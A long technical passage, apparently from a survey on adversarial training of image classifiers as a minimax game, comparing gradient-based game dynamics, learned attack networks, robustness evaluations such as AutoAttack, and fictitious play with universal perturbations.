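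In alternating play, the attacker moves after seeing the defender's new x. The quantity x² + y² − hxy then stays constant, so for h below 2 the pair stays on an ellipse. With h = 0.1 and the same starting point, the pair's distance from the equilibrium stays between 0.98 and 1.03. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that in bilinear games with many variables, where the loss is linear in each side's parameters, simultaneous steps also diverge at every step size, while alternating steps stay bounded if the step is small enough.

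Alternating play circles the equilibrium without converging to it. Gidel and colleagues show that the average of its positions approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/t, where t is the number of steps. Under simultaneous play, both the positions and their average diverge. *On the $O(1/T)$ Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a similar rate for games whose equilibrium lies in the interior of the permitted strategies. Neither result applies directly to a network's weights, because the loss isn't linear in them.

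### Looking ahead

The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, makes each side respond to where the other is about to be. Both sides first take a trial step:

$$\tilde{x} = x-hy, \qquad \tilde{y}=y+hx$$

They then return to the starting point and take the real step using the gradients from the trial point:

$$x' = x-h\tilde{y}, \qquad y' = y+h\tilde{x}$$

Substituting the first line into the second gives x′ = (1 − h²)x − hy and y′ = (1 − h²)y + hx. Each step now multiplies the squared distance by 1 − h² + h⁴, which is less than 1 for any h below 1. The pair still rotates, but it spirals inward. With h = 0.1, the distance after 100 steps is about 0.61 times its starting value.

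Extragradient computes two gradients for every update. Optimistic updates compute only one, on the assumption that the gradient will keep changing as it just did. Each side steps along twice its current gradient minus its previous one. Gidel and colleagues derived the same rule by reusing the gradient from the last trial point, and called it extrapolation from the past. In the xy game, it converges at nearly the same rate as extragradient.

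With unrolling, only the defender computes its opponent's next few steps and differentiates through them. After one attacker step, y becomes y + hx, so the defender minimizes x(y + hx), whose gradient with respect to x is y + 2hx. The extra term, 2hx, pulls x toward zero.

Hamm and Mehra replace the unrolled steps with a penalty similar to the one they used against FGSM. The defender minimizes

$$f(\theta,\phi)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\left\|\frac{\partial f(\theta,\phi)}{\partial \phi}\right\|_2^2$$

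which discourages classifiers that leave the attack network a steep slope to climb. In the xy game that slope is x, so the penalty adds γx to the defender's gradient. With simultaneous steps and γ below 2, the squared distance changes by an average factor of 1 − hγ + h² per step, and the spiral turns inward only if γ is larger than h. Unrolling one step has the same effect as γ = 2h. Hamm and Mehra's derivation sets γ equal to the attacker's step size, which in this game would stop the outward spiral and do no more. Their experiments used γ = 1, so the penalty was much stronger than the derivation suggests.

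| Update in the xy game, h = 0.1 | Distance after 100 steps, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 |
| Alternating | Between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 |
| Simultaneous with penalty, γ = 1 | About 0.01 |

The penalty looks far better than extragradient in the table because, in this game, penalizing the attacker's slope pulls x straight to its equilibrium value. In a neural network, a small slope could mean that the classifier is robust or that the attack network is stuck in a flat region with better attacks farther away. The second case would be a form of gradient masking in the attack network's parameters.

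Guarantees for the other methods also depend on the shape of the loss. Extragradient converges in monotone games, which include every game whose loss is convex in the defender's parameters and concave in the attacker's. *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (2020) describes a somewhat larger class but notes that the standard result assumes exact gradients. For noisy gradients, such as those from small batches of images, it proves that a version with separate step sizes for the trial step and the update converges. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) finds that alternating updates also help several of these methods converge, though its theory doesn't cover noise or constraints.

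The loss of a deep classifier and an attack network is neither convex nor concave. A pure equilibrium may not exist, and gradient methods can get stuck in limit cycles, loops that attract nearby paths. A method should pass the test of the xy game, but passing is therefore only weak evidence of how it will behave on neural networks. Gidel and colleagues' techniques improved two standard measures of GAN image quality by 4% to 6%. This is a useful gain, but it hardly suggests that rotation was the main obstacle.

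### A small attack network on digits

Hamm and Mehra's attack network has three fully connected layers of 300 units and takes the image and its correct label as input. They first trained new attack networks against frozen classifiers that had learned to resist FGSM. The table gives MNIST error rates for two of these classifiers, the one from the 80 rounds of FGSM retraining and the one trained with the gradient penalty and fresh FGSM attacks at every step. Pixels again run from −1 to 1.

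| Budget | 80-round classifier, new FGSM | 80-round classifier, new attack network | Penalty classifier, new FGSM | Penalty classifier, new attack network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.7% | 78.6% | 2.5% | 49.8% |
| 0.2 | 13.1% | 100% | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| 0.3 | 4.3% | 88.7% | 3.6% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 3.1% | 100% | 2.6% | 100% |

(The paper's own comparison of the two attacks prints worst-case FGSM errors for some classifiers under the heading for new attacks. The FGSM columns above use the figures from its separate FGSM experiment.)

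They then trained classifiers and attack networks together for 100,000 steps, once with plain alternating updates and once with the penalty on the attack network's slope. After training, they froze each classifier and tested it with a new attack network and with FGSM.

| Budget | Plain updates, new attack network | With penalty, new attack network | Plain updates, FGSM | With penalty, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
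| 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 15.8% | 11.6% |
| 0.4 | 89.7% | 36.4% | 33.4% | 7.9% |

Up to a budget of 0.3, joint training, with or without the penalty, nearly eliminated the weakness that had ruined the FGSM-trained classifiers. It also gave fair resistance to FGSM, which was not used to train either classifier. But at a budget of 0.4, a new attack network caused an error rate of 89.7% in the classifier trained with plain updates and 36.4% in the one trained with the penalty. The evidence for the penalty comes mostly from this budget, since the differences at smaller budgets are tiny.

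The failure at 0.4 doesn't look like a cycle. Hamm and Mehra plot test error during training from random starting points, and the error settles under both methods, though at different levels. In the xy game the loss rises and falls twice in every lap, so a similar rotation here should have made the error swing. Training more likely settled where the existing attack network could no longer improve by small steps, while one trained from scratch could find better attacks. They did not score saved classifiers against saved attack networks, so a slower rotation among weaknesses that cause similar error rates is still possible.

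On CIFAR-10, the penalty made almost no difference. With budgets from 0.05 to 0.08, new attack networks caused error rates of 23.9% to 26.6% in classifiers trained with the penalty and 23.8% to 25.8% in those trained without it. An ordinary classifier's error rate on clean images is about 22%, so both kinds of classifier resisted these networks almost completely. But training against an attack network gave almost no protection against FGSM, which takes a single gradient step and still caused error rates of 72% to 78%, compared with 77% to 82% for a classifier with no defense.

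The attack network was probably too limited for color photographs. Against the undefended classifier at a budget of 0.05, it produced an error rate of 50.4%, while FGSM produced 76.6%. The network's last hidden layer has 300 units, so before clipping, every perturbation is a combination of at most 300 patterns plus a fixed one. A color image has 3,072 values, and FGSM can choose whether to raise or lower each one separately.

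### More attacker steps per update

Wang and Yu used larger convolutional attack networks and trained the classifier on clean and attacked images with equal weight. They added the same kind of penalty on the attack network's slope, with γ = 0.01. They reasoned, much as in the xy game, that if an update to the classifier leaves the attacker a steep slope, the attacker can quickly undo the gain, and training zigzags. At an equilibrium the slope is zero, so the penalty does not change the available solutions.

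They also found that the classifier tended to overpower the attack network when both took one step at a time. The attack network would eventually seem unable to improve, but training it for more steps produced a stronger attack. They therefore gave the attack network five gradient steps on the same batch for each classifier update. On MNIST, they repeated this five times, so the attack network took 25 steps for each classifier step.

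The table compares the resulting classifiers with networks that Wang and Yu trained against ten-step PGD. Perturbations were limited to 0.3 for MNIST and 8/256 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 98.7% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| MNIST, attack network | 99.3% | 94.7% | 87.1% |
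| CIFAR-10, PGD | 75.3% | 47.6% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, attack network | 91.1% | 72.8% | 44.3% |

The MNIST classifier is a clear advance on the one from Hamm and Mehra, who did not test theirs with PGD. The CIFAR-10 result is more surprising, since the classifier is more accurate than a PGD-trained one under PGD attack and also much more accurate on clean images. This is partly because the baseline is weak, as Mądry and colleagues' larger PGD-trained network had about 87% clean accuracy.

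Going from one gradient step to ten, as shown in the last two columns, lowered the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by about 6 points and the other's by 28. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the accuracy of the classifier trained with an attack network fell from 91.5% under FGSM to 38.0% under PGD. When accuracy is still dropping that steeply, ten steps may not be enough to find the lowest accuracy an attack can cause.

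Wang and Yu emphasize attacks computed on other networks. They consider these closer to what their attack network represents, since after training it doesn't use the classifier's gradients. On CIFAR-10, their classifier kept 66.7% to 81.7% accuracy against such attacks. The most damaging attack was computed on a network trained by the same method with a different random seed. A PGD-trained classifier kept 55.7% to 74.2%, but its clean accuracy was much lower to begin with.

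An experiment by Wang and Yu suggests that the design of the attack network matters less than one would expect. They tried versions that received the image, only random numbers, or only the class label. A label-only network can produce just ten perturbations at any one time, one per class. Depending on the version, the attacks reduced a fixed, undefended CIFAR-10 classifier to between 6.1% and 45.3% accuracy. Yet joint training with any of the versions produced classifiers with 33% to 38% accuracy under ten-step PGD, and the label-only version gave the highest accuracy. Wang and Yu conclude that step sizes and the number of steps per side affect the result more than the architecture does.

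This may be because the attacker changes during training. Ten fixed perturbations would be easy to learn, but ten that change after every classifier update can cover many directions over a full training run. If so, the classifier benefits from these changes, as long as it retains earlier defenses.

### Attack networks that receive the classifier's gradient

Jiang and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2018, address the lag more directly. They compare three attack networks. The "naive" one receives only the image. The gradient attacker also receives the gradient of the classifier's loss at that image, and so has the same information as FGSM but can learn a better way to use it. The two-step attacker applies the same network twice, computing a new gradient in between, much like a two-step PGD attack with a learned update rule. (Lee, Han and Lee had trained a gradient-fed attack network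 in 2017, though Wang and Yu note that its two sides optimized different objectives.)

On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained with the naive attacker had 94.5% accuracy on clean images but only 0.01% under 20-step PGD. Jiang and colleagues report that the attack network's training was severely unstable without the classifier's gradient. A slimmer network that compressed the image internally was unstable even with the gradient, until they added a connection that carried the input directly to the last layer.

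The results were much better with the gradient. The table shows results on CIFAR-100, where the paper's own PGD baseline was trained on the same kind of network. The perturbation budget was 0.031, about 8/255, and each accuracy is the lowest of five runs.

| Attacker in training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 62.7% | 23.8% | 22.1% | 1,355 |
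| Gradient attacker | 62.2% | 28.7% | 26.7% | 623 |
| Two-step attacker | 61.0% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 825 |

On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained with the two-step attacker had 54.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 52.1% under 100 steps. Accuracy again fell only slightly with more steps, whereas it fell steeply in Wang and Yu's results.

Using the gradient as an input helps with lag because it always comes from the current classifier, even when the attack network's parameters are a little out of date. Those parameters encode a way of turning gradients into perturbations, and this mapping changes more slowly than the perturbations that work against a particular classifier.

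At the end of training, these attackers were nearly as effective against their own classifiers as PGD. The two-step attacker reduced its classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 52.7%, and 100-step PGD reduced it to 52.1%. For the gradient attacker's classifier, the figures were 49.7% and 47.7%. In Hamm and Mehra's experiment at budget 0.4, by contrast, a new attack network did far more damage than the settled training curve suggested.

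Still, Wang and Yu trained classifiers with some resistance to PGD using attack networks that did not have the gradient, so Jiang and colleagues' comparison does not show that an attack network must have it. Wang and Yu used extra attacker steps, the slope penalty and clean images in the loss, and neither paper tested which of these was responsible for the resistance. Jiang and colleagues used another technique from GAN training, giving the classifier and the attack network different learning rates.

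### Stronger attacks

Jiang and colleagues ran several checks for gradient masking. Iterative attacks grew stronger with more steps, attacks transferred from other networks did less damage than direct ones, and very large perturbations defeated the classifier completely. Even so, the classifier trained with the slim version of the gradient attacker had 53.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD but 42.7% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative method with a different loss.

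AutoAttack, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced, provides a more demanding test. The paper retested dozens of published defenses, including one with a learned attacker by Jang and colleagues (2019). Their attack network receives the image, the classifier's gradient and random noise, and a term in its loss rewards variety. The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the published 37.4% to 35.0%, a drop no larger than the one for Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, which fell from 47.0% to 44.0%. The learned attacker had produced real robustness, though less of it. (The two defenses were not trained under matching conditions.)

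On MNIST, the same method's accuracy under attack fell from 94.6% to 88.0%. Most of that drop came from Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. It left the classifier at 88.0% on its own, while the best gradient-based attack in the set left it at 93.6%. The corresponding figures for Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier were 88.6% and 90.6%. Some gradient masking in Jang and colleagues' classifier would explain the wider gap.

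The comparison did not include Jiang and colleagues' main classifiers, but it casts doubt on their most impressive results. In a second experiment, they added a gradient attacker to adversarial interpolation training, which alters both images and labels using other images from the data. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under 100-step PGD from 67.8% to 79.2%. AutoAttack later reduced the accuracy of interpolation training alone from the published 68.7% to 36.5%. The baseline's apparent robustness was therefore largely an artifact of weak testing, and the 79.2% result needs retesting before anyone relies on it.

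*Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) is an example of how a classifier trained with an attack network can look better than it is. The attack network takes only random numbers as input and learns to push the classifier's internal representations of attacked images away from those of clean ones, while the classifier learns to keep them together. The table compares their CIFAR-10 classifier with PGD training at a budget of 8/255.

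| Test | PGD training | Training with the attack network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 87.3% | 94.2% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 47.3% | 65.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.9% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 45.3% | 48.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps | 46.5% | 27.5% |

Training with the attack network gives accuracy 18 points higher than PGD training under ten-step PGD but 19 points lower under the last attack, so testing with ten-step PGD alone would be misleading. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, Baytaş and Deb's classifiers stayed ahead of PGD training on all the iterative tests, but their method takes its distance measure from an earlier defense, feature scattering, whose CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 60.6% to 36.6% under AutoAttack.

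Wang and Yu's classifier had the same high clean accuracy and the same steep drop from one-step to ten-step attacks, so its 44.3% is doubtful too, although the AutoAttack paper's comparison did not include this classifier. The more trustworthy gains come from training against attackers that use the classifier's gradient, which are the attackers most similar to PGD.

### Restarting the attacker

If training cycles because the attacker carries old parameters forward, one solution is to restart the attacker each time. *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* (Fiez, Jin and colleagues, 2021) treats the attacker as a fixed algorithm A, such as ten steps of gradient ascent from a random start. The defender then minimizes f(θ, A(θ)), which depends only on its own parameters. The gradient includes the algorithm's reaction to a change in θ, like the second term in Hamm and Mehra's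 chain rule. Unrolled GANs also account for the opponent's reaction, but they continue from the opponent's latest parameters, so its past still affects training. With a restarted attacker, only the defender's parameters carry over between steps, so the two players cannot rotate around each other. Fiez and colleagues prove that the defender makes almost monotonic progress on a smoothed version of its loss, which rules out limit cycles, and that it comes within a tolerance ϵ of a stationary point after a number of steps proportional to 1/ϵ⁴.

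The xy game shows both the benefit and a cost. Suppose the attacker restarts at y₀ and takes T steps of size h. Its gradient is x at every step, so it ends at y₀ + Thx, and the defender's loss is x(y₀ + Thx). If y₀ is zero on average, the expected loss is Thx², a simple bowl with its minimum at the equilibrium. But if y₀ averages m, the minimum is at

$$x=-\frac{m}{2Th}$$

The defender settles at the wrong point, but more attacker steps bring it closer to the right one. A defender that leaves out the attacker's reaction settles at −m/(Th), twice as far from the right point.

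Fiez and colleagues saw this pattern in a one-parameter GAN on which ordinary gradient steps always cycled. When starting points were between −0.1 and 0.1, their method converged to the correct answer with ten discriminator steps per update. When starting points were between −0.5 and 1, training with 100 steps was stable but missed the answer, though by less if the gradient included the discriminator's reaction. With 1,000 steps, it reached the answer with or without that term. Training can therefore avoid cycling and still give a poor result, and the attacker's strength still matters.

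For the same reason, the guarantee does not rule out gradient masking. A defender can reach a stationary point by making the chosen algorithm fail, as the classifier in the one-pixel example did with FGSM. Fiez and colleagues allow several algorithms at once, with the defender facing whichever does the most damage, but an attack outside the set could still succeed.

The theory also excludes PGD, because its projection step keeps the attack from always changing smoothly with the classifier's parameters. In their MNIST experiment, Fiez and colleagues therefore used gradient ascent without that step, which meant the perturbation had no fixed size limit. The classifier was more robust to attacks of several lengths and step sizes when its training accounted for the attacker's reaction. In the worst case, the constants in the theory grow exponentially with the number of attack steps, but the gradients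 that Fiez and colleagues measured grew much more slowly.

PGD training already restarts its attacker on every batch, which may be largely why it is more stable than a GAN. Restarting an attack network is far less practical, because it discards the learned skill that makes these networks attractive and requires training from scratch. Hamm and Mehra's settings list 30,000 training steps for a single attack network, and repeating them after every classifier update would take an enormous amount of computation.

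Some recent work trains the attack network and the classifier separately instead of jointly. *The Power of Many* (2025) trains an attack network against a classifier that restarts from random weights at the beginning of every epoch, so the network can't specialize against any one classifier. It then freezes the attack network and uses it to alter images while training other classifiers. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains a network that produces a distribution of perturbations for each image and label, then trains the main model on samples from it. *GENADA* (2026) applies an attack network repeatedly to time-series data, against a fixed classifier.

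Like Tramèr and colleagues' frozen networks, a frozen attack network rules out a cycle but can't adapt to the defender.

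## Training on all past attacks: fictitious play and universal perturbations

In fictitious play, an early game theory procedure, each side responds to everything the other has done so far. The defender therefore keeps accounting for old attacks after the attacker switches to new ones.

### Matching pennies with a memory

In matching pennies, players who respond only to the last move repeat the same four steps forever. Suppose each side instead counts the opponent's past moves and plays the best response to their frequencies. The defender, who wants the coins to match, shows whichever face the attacker has shown more often. The attacker shows the face the defender has shown less often. If the counts are tied, a player repeats its last move. Both start on heads and move at the same time.

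| Rounds | Defender | Attacker | Defender's share of heads so far | Attacker's share of heads so far | Exploitability of the defender's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 2–3 | Heads | Tails | 100% | 33% | 1 |
| 4–7 | Tails | Tails | 43% | 14% | 0.14 |
| 8–13 | Tails | Heads | 23% | 54% | 0.54 |
| 14–21 | Heads | Heads | 52% | 71% | 0.05 |
| 22–31 | Heads | Tails | 68% | 48% | 0.35 |
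| 32–43 | Tails | Tails | 49% | 35% | 0.02 |
| 44–57 | Tails | Heads | 37% | 51% | 0.26 |

The players still go through the four pairs of moves in the same order as before, but they stay on each pair longer, because each new round changes the average of a longer history less. The shares of heads swing around one half, and the swings shrink. The defender's exploitability peaks at 0.54, then 0.35, then 0.26, and the peak at round t is roughly 2/√t.

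Averaging therefore doesn't stop the cycle, but the opposite halves of the cycle cancel out in the average. The defender's choice in any single round is still predictable, and an attacker who predicts it wins. To benefit from the average, the defender has to randomize, choosing heads with a probability equal to the fraction of past rounds in which it played heads.

### Where the averages converge

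George Brown proposed fictitious play in a 1949 report and a 1951 paper as a way to solve games. In his version the players update in turn, as Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, but in nearly all later work they update simultaneously. Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that, for both versions and every finite two-player zero-sum game, the payoff that each player's average strategy guarantees approaches the value of the game as the number of rounds grows. She also noted that the alternating version seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

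Her proof is by induction on the size of the game. If some move is never a best response during a long window of rounds, play in that window is the same as in a smaller game without that move, and the theorem already holds for the smaller game. If every move is a best response at some point in the window, no move's total payoff can have fallen far behind the others, so the gap between the two sides' guarantees is small compared with the total number of rounds.

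The theorem guarantees that the averages approach the set of equilibria, which may contain many points. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, shows that in some games the averages never settle on a single equilibrium. In one example, a player earns 1 for matching the opponent's coin and 0 otherwise, but the opponent also has a safe move that always gives the player 1/4. Any share of heads between 25% and 75% is then optimal, and the player's average keeps shifting. This does a defender little harm, since every strategy in the set has zero exploitability. But someone who tracks only how far the average moves could mistake successful training for instability.

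The guarantee does not hold outside zero-sum games. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) gives a counterexample in which each player picks 1, 2 or 3. Player 1 earns 1 if the numbers match. Player 2 earns 1 for answering 1 with 3, 3 with 2, or 2 with 1. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time. Under fictitious play, they instead cycle through (1,1), (1,3), (3,3), (3,2), (2,2) and (2,1). Each run of one pair is eventually about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so each cycle takes nearly ten times as long as the last. The newest run is therefore always a large part of the history, and the averages circle the equilibrium without converging to it. In matching pennies, runs grow by only two rounds each time, so a new run eventually becomes a negligible share of the history.

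Shapley's example matters for adversarial training because the attacker and defender don't always optimize exactly opposite losses. Cevher's image attacker, for instance, maximizes a different quantity from the one the defender minimizes. Training on every past attack does not guarantee convergence in such a game.

### Regret and the averaging bound

Robinson's theorem is one case of a more general link between learning and equilibrium. A player's regret is the difference between what the best single strategy would have earned over all past rounds and what the player actually earned. Let u(x, y) be the defender's expected payoff when the defender uses mixed strategy x and the attacker uses y. After T rounds, the total regrets of the defender and the attacker are

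$$R_1=\max_x\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(x,y_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(x_t,y_t),\qquad R_2=\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(x_t,y_t)-\min_y\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(x_t,y)$$

When the two are added, the payoffs actually earned cancel. Expected payoff is linear in each side's probabilities, so playing x against each past attack in turn earns, on average, exactly what x earns against the average attack ȳ. The same holds for the defender's average x̄. Dividing by T gives

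$$\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\min_y u(\bar x,y)=\frac{R_1+R_2}{T}$$

The left side is called the duality gap. The value of the game lies between its two terms, so the gap is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. If both players' average regrets are small, both average strategies must be close to equilibrium.

We can check this with the 57 rounds in the table. The defender's total payoff was −7, while always showing heads would have earned +1, so its regret is 8. The attacker earned +7 and could have earned +15 by always showing heads, so its regret is also 8. The sum of the regrets divided by 57 is 0.28, which equals the defender's exploitability of 0.26 plus the attacker's 0.02.

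The derivation does not depend on how the players choose their moves, so it holds for any learning rule with small regret. Fictitious play does not guarantee small regret against every opponent. An attacker who knows the rule can predict the defender's next face and win every round. Always showing whichever face was better in hindsight would have at least broken even, so the defender's average regret never falls below 1. Regularized learning rules avoid this by subtracting from the accumulated payoffs a penalty that favors randomizing. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a continuous-time version in which a player's average regret is at most a constant divided by the elapsed time, whatever the opponent does. In discrete rounds, the worst-case average regret shrinks more slowly, as 1/√t after t rounds.

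### The average and the current strategy

Players can have small regret without settling down. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which every move has positive probability, almost every path of their continuous-time rule returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Both players' average strategies approach equilibrium while their current strategies keep cycling.

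In matching pennies with the most common penalty, an entropy-based one, the path is a closed loop. A defender that starts at 90% heads against an evenly mixing attacker keeps returning to 90%, where its exploitability is 0.8, no matter how long training lasts or how small the regret becomes. Real training takes discrete steps, which can turn such a loop into an outward spiral, as in the xy game.

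So a defender trained in a game like this may be highly exploitable if the developer releases its last saved version, even though the theory guarantees a good average strategy. The current strategies can converge only if the game's equilibrium is unique and pure, which Mertikopoulos and colleagues call a fairly restrictive requirement.

### How long the averages take

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap under fictitious play always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, the rate in matching pennies. The general upper bound from Robinson's proof is far weaker. For m moves on one side and n on the other, it is of order

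$$t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$$

In 2014, Daskalakis and Pan disproved the conjecture with a game in which a player scores only by matching the opponent's choice among n moves. In this game, the gap can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n). But their result depends on breaking ties between equally good moves in a carefully chosen, changing way, so it left open whether ordinary fictitious play could be this slow.

Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, closed that loophole with a game of ten moves per side in which no ties occur after the first round. The game contains three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long phase, then moves to the next, and the links between the copies undo part of the progress each time. After k phases, the number of rounds is proportional to k³ and the best move's accumulated payoff is proportional to k². The payoff per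 round, which sets the gap, therefore falls only as 1/k, or t^(−1/3) after t rounds.

A year later, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this to every whole number k from 2 upward. Their game for k has (k + 1)² − 5 moves per side, again with no ties after the first round, and its gap shrinks as t to the power −1/k. Halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds in the game with 20 moves per side, and 256 times as many in the game with 76. So no single power of t bounds the speed of fictitious play in all finite zero-sum games. They checked the result in Lean, a proof-checking language.

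These games are specially built, and the 1/√t rate does hold for some simpler families, including generalized rock-paper-scissors. Still, the specially built ones show that training on every past move can make learning very slow. In round t, the newest move makes up only 1/t of the history, so a defender late in training hardly reacts to it.

In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) change that weight. In each round they give the newest best responses the share that minimizes the duality gap, but never less than a small minimum. Without the minimum, the method can get stuck in rock-paper-scissors, where the best immediate share is sometimes zero. They prove that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T, with a constant that depends on the game, and in their experiments on random games the method was faster than ordinary fictitious play. Choosing the share requires computing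 the gap for many candidate mixtures. That is easy with a table of payoffs, but for neural networks each evaluation would mean training a new attacker and a new defender.

### One perturbation for every image

Fictitious play needs a record of each side's past strategies. For most image attacks, the record would have to include a separate perturbation for every image in every round. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues, 2018) uses universal perturbations, which make the record much smaller. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image, so storing one attack takes no more memory than one picture.

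To find the pattern, the attacker starts from a small change and updates it on one batch of images at a time. At each step it computes the sign of the loss gradient at every pixel of each image, averages the signs over the batch, moves the pattern in the direction of that average and clips it to the budget. On CIFAR-10 this took 20,000 steps per pattern.

Let D₀ be the clean training set and Dᵢ the same images with the i-th pattern added. Let fᵢ be the i-th classifier and L(f, D) the average loss of classifier f on dataset D. In round n, fictitious play has the attacker find the pattern ξ that does the most damage on average to all past classifiers:

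$$\xi_n=\arg\max_{\xi}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}L(f_i,D_\xi)$$

The defender trains the classifier that does best on average over all past datasets:

$$f_n=\arg\min_f\;\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}L(f,D_i)$$

At the end, the defender keeps every classifier and picks one of them uniformly at random whenever it has to label an image. This mixture is the average strategy in Robinson's theorem. (Her theorem assumes finitely many strategies and exact best responses, which gradient training can only approximate.)

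Keeping dozens of networks ready for use takes a lot of memory, so Pérolat and colleagues replace the mixture with one network. They train it on the average of the losses that the stored classifiers minimized:

$$\tilde f_n=\arg\min_f\;\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}L^{i}(f),\qquad L^{0}(f)=L(f,D_0),\quad L^{i}(f)=\frac1i\sum_{j=0}^{i-1}L(f,D_j)$$

This changes how much each dataset counts. At n = 3 there are three stored datasets and four losses to average.

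| Loss | Clean images | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L⁰ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L¹ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| L³ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | 71% | 21% | 8% |

Older data get more weight because every later classifier trained on them, while only the last classifier trained on the newest attack. The imbalance grows with the number of rounds, and the paper's settings imply at least 45 rounds on CIFAR-10. At n = 45, the clean images would get about 12% of the weight and the newest attack about 0.05%, whereas equal weighting would give each 2.2%. The newer half of the stored datasets would get about 15% in total.

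The attacker's side of the procedure is also simpler in practice. Pérolat and colleagues' listed algorithm trains the single network for several thousand steps, finds a pattern that fools the current network, and adds the pattern to the store. The attacker no longer responds to past classifiers, so only the defender responds to its opponent's past moves.

### What the image experiments found

Pérolat and colleagues tested each classifier with a universal pattern that was computed against it and that it had not yet trained on. They report the results as curves over the course of training.

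On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16 brightness levels, their classifier had the highest accuracy under attack. On clean images, ordinary training was the most accurate, their method was slightly less accurate, and adversarial training was the least accurate. They were surprised that adversarial training gave no robustness to the universal patterns. On CIFAR-100, with a budget of 8 levels, their classifier's accuracy under attack almost matched the standard accuracy. They also applied the method to ImageNet with a budget of 24 levels.

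In another set of experiments, the attacker placed a round patch on each image at a random position and angle. The patch's diameter was 0.4 times the image size on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 times on ImageNet. On both datasets, training with stored patches made the classifier considerably more robust than ordinary training did, though it slightly lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. Pérolat and colleagues knew of no other defense against patches, so they compared their method only with ordinary training.

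The defender withstood each new pattern despite never having seen it and giving recent patterns little weight, so its training on old patterns must have carried over to new ones. This would happen if the attacker kept returning to a few weaknesses, or if the patterns all resembled one another. The experiments include no cross-play table that could distinguish between these explanations.

The comparison with adversarial training cannot show that memory was responsible for the gain, because the two methods also trained on different kinds of attack. The baseline trained on PGD attacks computed separately for each image, whereas the test used universal patterns. Pérolat and colleagues considered but rejected a baseline that would compute a new universal pattern for every batch, because each pattern takes several orders of magnitude longer to compute than a per-image attack. A simpler control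 would compute one new pattern per round, as their method did, but train only on clean images and the newest pattern. This would have taken no more computation than their method.

The baseline's complete failure on CIFAR-10 is also suspicious. A per-image attacker could choose a universal pattern, so a classifier that resists all per-image changes of 16 levels must also resist universal ones of that size. The baseline had evidently not become robust at that budget, which Pérolat and colleagues describe as large by the standards of the field. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018), by contrast, called adversarial training "surprisingly effective" against universal perturbations, although the training reduced clean accuracy more than necessary.

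Later work reduced the computation needed to train against universal patterns. In *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018), the attacker keeps one pattern throughout training and improves it by a simple step each time the classifier changes. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that this is enough to build classifiers robust to universal attacks, so a defender evidently doesn't need to store past patterns. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports that training on a fixed pattern computed in advance brings only marginal gains. These results suggest that the attack has to keep changing with the classifier, but it remains unclear whether also training on old attacks helps.

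### Averaging strategies, attacks or weights

The step from the random mixture to the single network is easy to overlook because people describe both as averaging over the past. They also use that description for a third practice, averaging the parameters of networks saved during training.

| What training combines | What the defender uses afterward | Does the regret bound apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The saved classifiers, as a random mixture | All of them, with a new random choice for each decision | Yes |
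| The past attacks, in one training set | One network | No |
| The weights of saved classifiers | One network | Not for deep networks |

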